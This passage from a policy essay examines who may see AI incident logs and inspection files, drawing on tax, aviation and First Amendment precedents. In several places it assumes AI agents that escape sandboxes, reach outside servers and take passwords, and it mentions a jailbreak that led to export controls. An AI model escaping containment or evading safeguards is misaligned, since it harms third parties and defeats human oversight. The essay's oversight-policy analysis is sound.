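Aggregate findings are the weakest level, because readers could often guess which of the few frontier developers had a problem. They can also come too late. The FRONTIER Act would require an anonymized summary of incidents for Congress and the president only once a year, starting by January 2028, so a developer might wait months to learn from a rival's mistake.

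The five levels also leave out the company whose server the agent reached. That company needs to know within hours the addresses the agent used, the accounts it entered and any passwords it took. A law should require the developer to send the company these details directly, without waiting for an evaluator to finish a report.

### Officials who may ask for the file

**Other agencies.** The Trade Secrets Act binds federal officials in every agency, so any official who receives the log from the inspector must keep its secrets. But the Act does not stop the FTC, for example, from using the log in its probe of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act restricts incident reports to officials with a "specific need to know", but does not limit the purposes for which they may need them. American law on official statistics is stricter, because if an agency collects data under a promise to use it only for statistics,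 its staff may not use it for anything else. An AI law could likewise list the permitted purposes and require other agencies to state their purpose in a written request, which the inspector's agency would keep.

**Prosecutors.** US law usually lets agencies share information with prosecutors. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case brought by the government, because officials had not started that case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution. Tax returns have more protection. Since 1976, prosecutors investigating a non-tax crime have generally needed a judge's order to see a person's return. The same rule would suit inspection files, with an exception for an inspector who comes across evidence of a serious crime. Employees need separate protection because, unlike companies, they have a right not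 to incriminate themselves. If a law compels an engineer to answer, prosecutors should not be able to use her answers against her.

**Congress.** Secrecy laws seldom keep information from Congress. In 1980, a federal appeals court let the FTC give companies' trade secrets to congressional committees, reasoning that courts must presume committees will act responsibly. A committee can still publish what it receives. In December 2022, the House tax committee released six years of Donald Trump's tax returns, which it had obtained under a law that keeps returns secret from almost everyone else. An agency should tell the developer before it gives Congress a file, and should offer to let members read the most sensitive parts in a closed room, though they can refuse.

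**State attorneys general** might want the log so they can sue the developer. In 1985, two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give them companies' confidential merger filings, and states now often ask merging companies to waive that secrecy. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and IVO assessments. They could use these to seek penalties under the Act, but the bill does not address whether California, for example, could also use them in its own lawsuit against OpenAI. Congress should answer that question. It could also require each state to promise the same secrecy as the federal government before the state receives any information.

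**Allied governments.** Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models together since 2024, and an agent that escapes in California may attack a server in London. But the White House has not published its testing framework, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders can't tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The FTC has a workable rule for its own files. Before sharing one with a foreign law enforcement agency, it generally needs written assurance that the agency will keep the file confidential and use it only for law enforcement. An agreement to share AI files should also forbid the ally from passing them to its intelligence services or companies without permission.

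### Evaluators who change jobs

A rival can learn a developer's secrets by hiring someone who has seen them. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having a developer's employees observe embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Observing an evaluator would make it harder for her to copy files, but she would still remember what she had read. It would also show the developer what she was looking for and discourage staff from speaking to her. A ban on working for more than one developer at once makes more sense for individuals than for whole organisations. An organisation-wide ban would prevent METR from assessing OpenAI and Anthropic in the same month, and few other groups have its experience.

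Neither measure covers an evaluator who finishes at one developer in March and joins another in April. For one year after leaving the government, a senior bank examiner may not, under federal law, work for a bank she recently examined. That rule is meant to prevent favours to the bank, so a similar rule for AI inspectors would not stop one from taking OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic.

An AI law should also stop an inspector from working on similar technology at a competitor, perhaps for a year. The restriction could be narrow, keeping someone who had studied a new training method off a rival's training team but allowing someone who had seen only security records to join it. Somebody would have to pay inspectors if the restriction kept them out of work, or fewer good researchers would take the job. Congress would probably have to write the rule, because California voids most contracts that stop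 people from changing jobs.

Some people move from government to AI companies. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who advised the White House on technology in 2025, joined OpenAI in June 2026 after a period at a think tank. There is no suggestion that he had inspection files. A government will struggle to find inspectors who understand the technology if it can't hire from developers or its staff can't later work for them, so a temporary restriction is better than a permanent ban.

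### How aviation limits the use of recordings

Aviation regulators have long wanted records that could incriminate the people who make them. Many airlines run a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, which collects data such as speed, height and engine settings from ordinary flights. If the data show that aircraft often approach an airport too fast, the airline can change its training before there is a crash.

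Section 13.401 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using data from an airline's approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must have a plan for correcting the problems it finds, and must report those corrections and aggregate data to the FAA. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline does not follow the plan.

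After a crash, the NTSB may release the parts of a cockpit voice recording's transcript that it considers relevant, but not the recording itself. A court can let people who sue obtain more if they need it for a fair trial, but it must prevent further disclosure. The FAA does not use the recordings to fine airlines or take away pilots' licences.

Who receives the information can also matter. In 1975, the FAA began to collect confidential safety reports from pilots, who were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them. NASA took over collecting them in 1976. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

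### Should AI logs have the same protection?

The best argument for protecting AI logs is that developers largely choose what to record. No American law requires them to keep a log of every agent run. If each log could lead to a fine, their lawyers might advise them to record less or delete logs sooner. Protection would also encourage developers to share near misses, which are much more common than disasters. A developer whose sandbox stopped 200 attempted escapes could teach others a lot, but it has little reason to volunteer a list that a regulator could read as 200 violations.

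The argument is weaker if the law requires logging. Airlines must carry recorders even if their pilots object, and an AI law could require logs in the same way. Even then, the developer would decide how carefully to search the logs, and protection would give it a reason to search them.

An AI regulator, however, often couldn't prove a violation without using the log. The FAA can usually rely on radar, maintenance records or witnesses instead of the airline's protected data. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas an escaped agent may harm people who have no connection to the developer.

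The aviation exception for deliberate acts would also be hard to apply, because an AI agent may plan its escape over many hours while the staff responsible for it are only careless. Unless the law limited the exception to deliberate acts by people, a developer could lose its protection every time an agent escaped.

Protection can also make officials too lenient. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the report under a programme that spares airlines a penalty if they report their own mistakes, even though Southwest kept flying the aircraft for days after reporting the problem. Two FAA inspectors later took the matter to Congress, and the airline paid $7.5 million. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office had become too close to the airline and relied too heavily on its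 disclosures.

On balance, a narrow protection seems worthwhile. If an agent tries to escape and fails, and the developer reports the attempt promptly and repairs the weakness, officials should not use the log to fine the company or its staff. The protection should end if the agent reaches an outside system, if someone conceals or alters evidence, or if the same weakness causes another incident after the developer claims to have repaired it.

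Officials should be able to use even a protected log to make safety decisions. If the log shows that a model is dangerous, they must be able to restrict the model, even if the developer experiences this as a punishment. The law should also state whether an inspector may use a protected log to look for other evidence. If she may not, a developer could make a violation almost impossible to prosecute by reporting it early.

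### Could officials use the files against a developer?

Developers also fear that officials will use inspection files for purposes unrelated to safety, such as denying a contract to a company that criticises the president. Events in 2026 make this fear reasonable, although nobody has shown that officials used an inspection file in any of them.

The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict how officials used its technology, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic opposed uses such as fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The two sides were still litigating the designation that summer.

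On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals use them, even inside the United States, so it switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Both models were offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

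The order was a private letter. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that it was apparently triggered by a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Accounts of what happened next differ. Mondaq says that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours.

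If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, they had a legitimate reason to act quickly. But Michael also said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and that the government had many other tools, including the Justice Department. He is responsible for how developers report incidents to the Super Intelligence Force. A developer that honestly reports an escape may therefore be giving evidence to someone who has endorsed using export controls to discipline AI companies, and whose department decides whether to buy the developer's models.

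The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it houses both CAISSI and the bureau that issued the June letter. CAISSI's own tests could reveal the next jailbreak that worries the bureau. Export officials should know if a model can help a hostile government attack a power grid, so a complete ban on sharing would be dangerous. But the law could let them use a finding only to deal with the danger it describes, and forbid anyone from using it when awarding contracts or responding to criticism.

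The FRONTIER Act would address part of the problem by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But officials might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, and the rule probably would not cover a decision to stop buying a company's products.

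### What courts and inspectors general can do

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional. A lower court later held that the official was immune from damages, so a company whose rights are violated may not be compensated. The same department will receive developers' incident reports under New York's RAISE Act.

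A company also has to prove why officials acted. Courts usually accept the government's stated reason, though in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency decisions. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but it might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

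Courts can also act too late to prevent misuse. In August 2025, the tax service gave immigration officials the addresses of about 47,000 people, despite the strict law on tax secrecy. A federal judge blocked the sharing policy in November, three months after the officials received the addresses.

An inspector general can look for misuse before anyone sues. If an access log records every official who opens an inspection file, the inspector general can check whether export or procurement staff read a developer's file shortly before acting against it. The inspector general can question those staff and report to Congress, but can't reverse their decision. Inspectors general also have limited independence. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

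Since 1998, tax law has also made it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the tax service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. A tax employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. A similar ban for inspections of AI developers would be valuable while CAISSI's relationship with the White House remains unclear. The president's staff could still set general priorities, such as more inspections of how developers contain their agents, but could not choose which companies are inspected.
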